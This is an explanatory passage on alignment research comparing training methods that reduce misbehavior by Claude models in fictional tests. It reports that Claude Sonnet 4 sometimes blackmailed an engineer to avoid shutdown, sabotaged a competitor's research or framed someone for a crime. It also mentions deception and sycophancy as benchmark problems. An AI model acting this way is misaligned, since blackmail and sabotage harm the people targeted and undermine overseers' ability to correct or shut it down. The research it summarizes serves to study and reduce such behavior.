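In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Across three such tests, it misbehaved 22% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reduce that rate.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the three tests |
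|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples behind the 15% figure closely resembled the tests, and the assistant resisted temptation in every one, yet training on them had little effect. Adding ethical reasoning to the same kind of example worked much better. The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no action to take, but they matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text.

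The approaches differed even more outside these tests. In a broader automated audit of the models' behavior by Kutasov and colleagues, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Similarly, training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on test-like dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not trained on such dilemmas.

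In the earlier school example's terms, training on test-like dilemmas mainly taught the trick T, while training on advice changed the shared cause C. Kutasov and colleagues argue that a model has to learn why one action is better than another. But their comparisons don't fully separate reasons from other aspects of quality. As one step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. A rewrite can improve an answer's judgment and tone as well as its reasoning.

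Other results from the same work suggest more directly that a model's character affects its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one fictional scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The task was the same, so the name presumably affected which character the model took on. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. If the bad character that Vetter and colleagues traced to web text comes from stories about villains, stories about admirable AIs could plausibly strengthen a good one.

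Gains from training directly on tests sometimes carry over beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks for one problem at a time. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks probably helped, because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them. Transfer between two measures of the same problem, such as deception, is also less demanding than transfer from blackmail to misbehavior in general. Anthropic adds that the audits are only proxies for real misbehavior, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

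However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This may be partly because a model can play many characters, and training may improve one without making the model adopt it everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.
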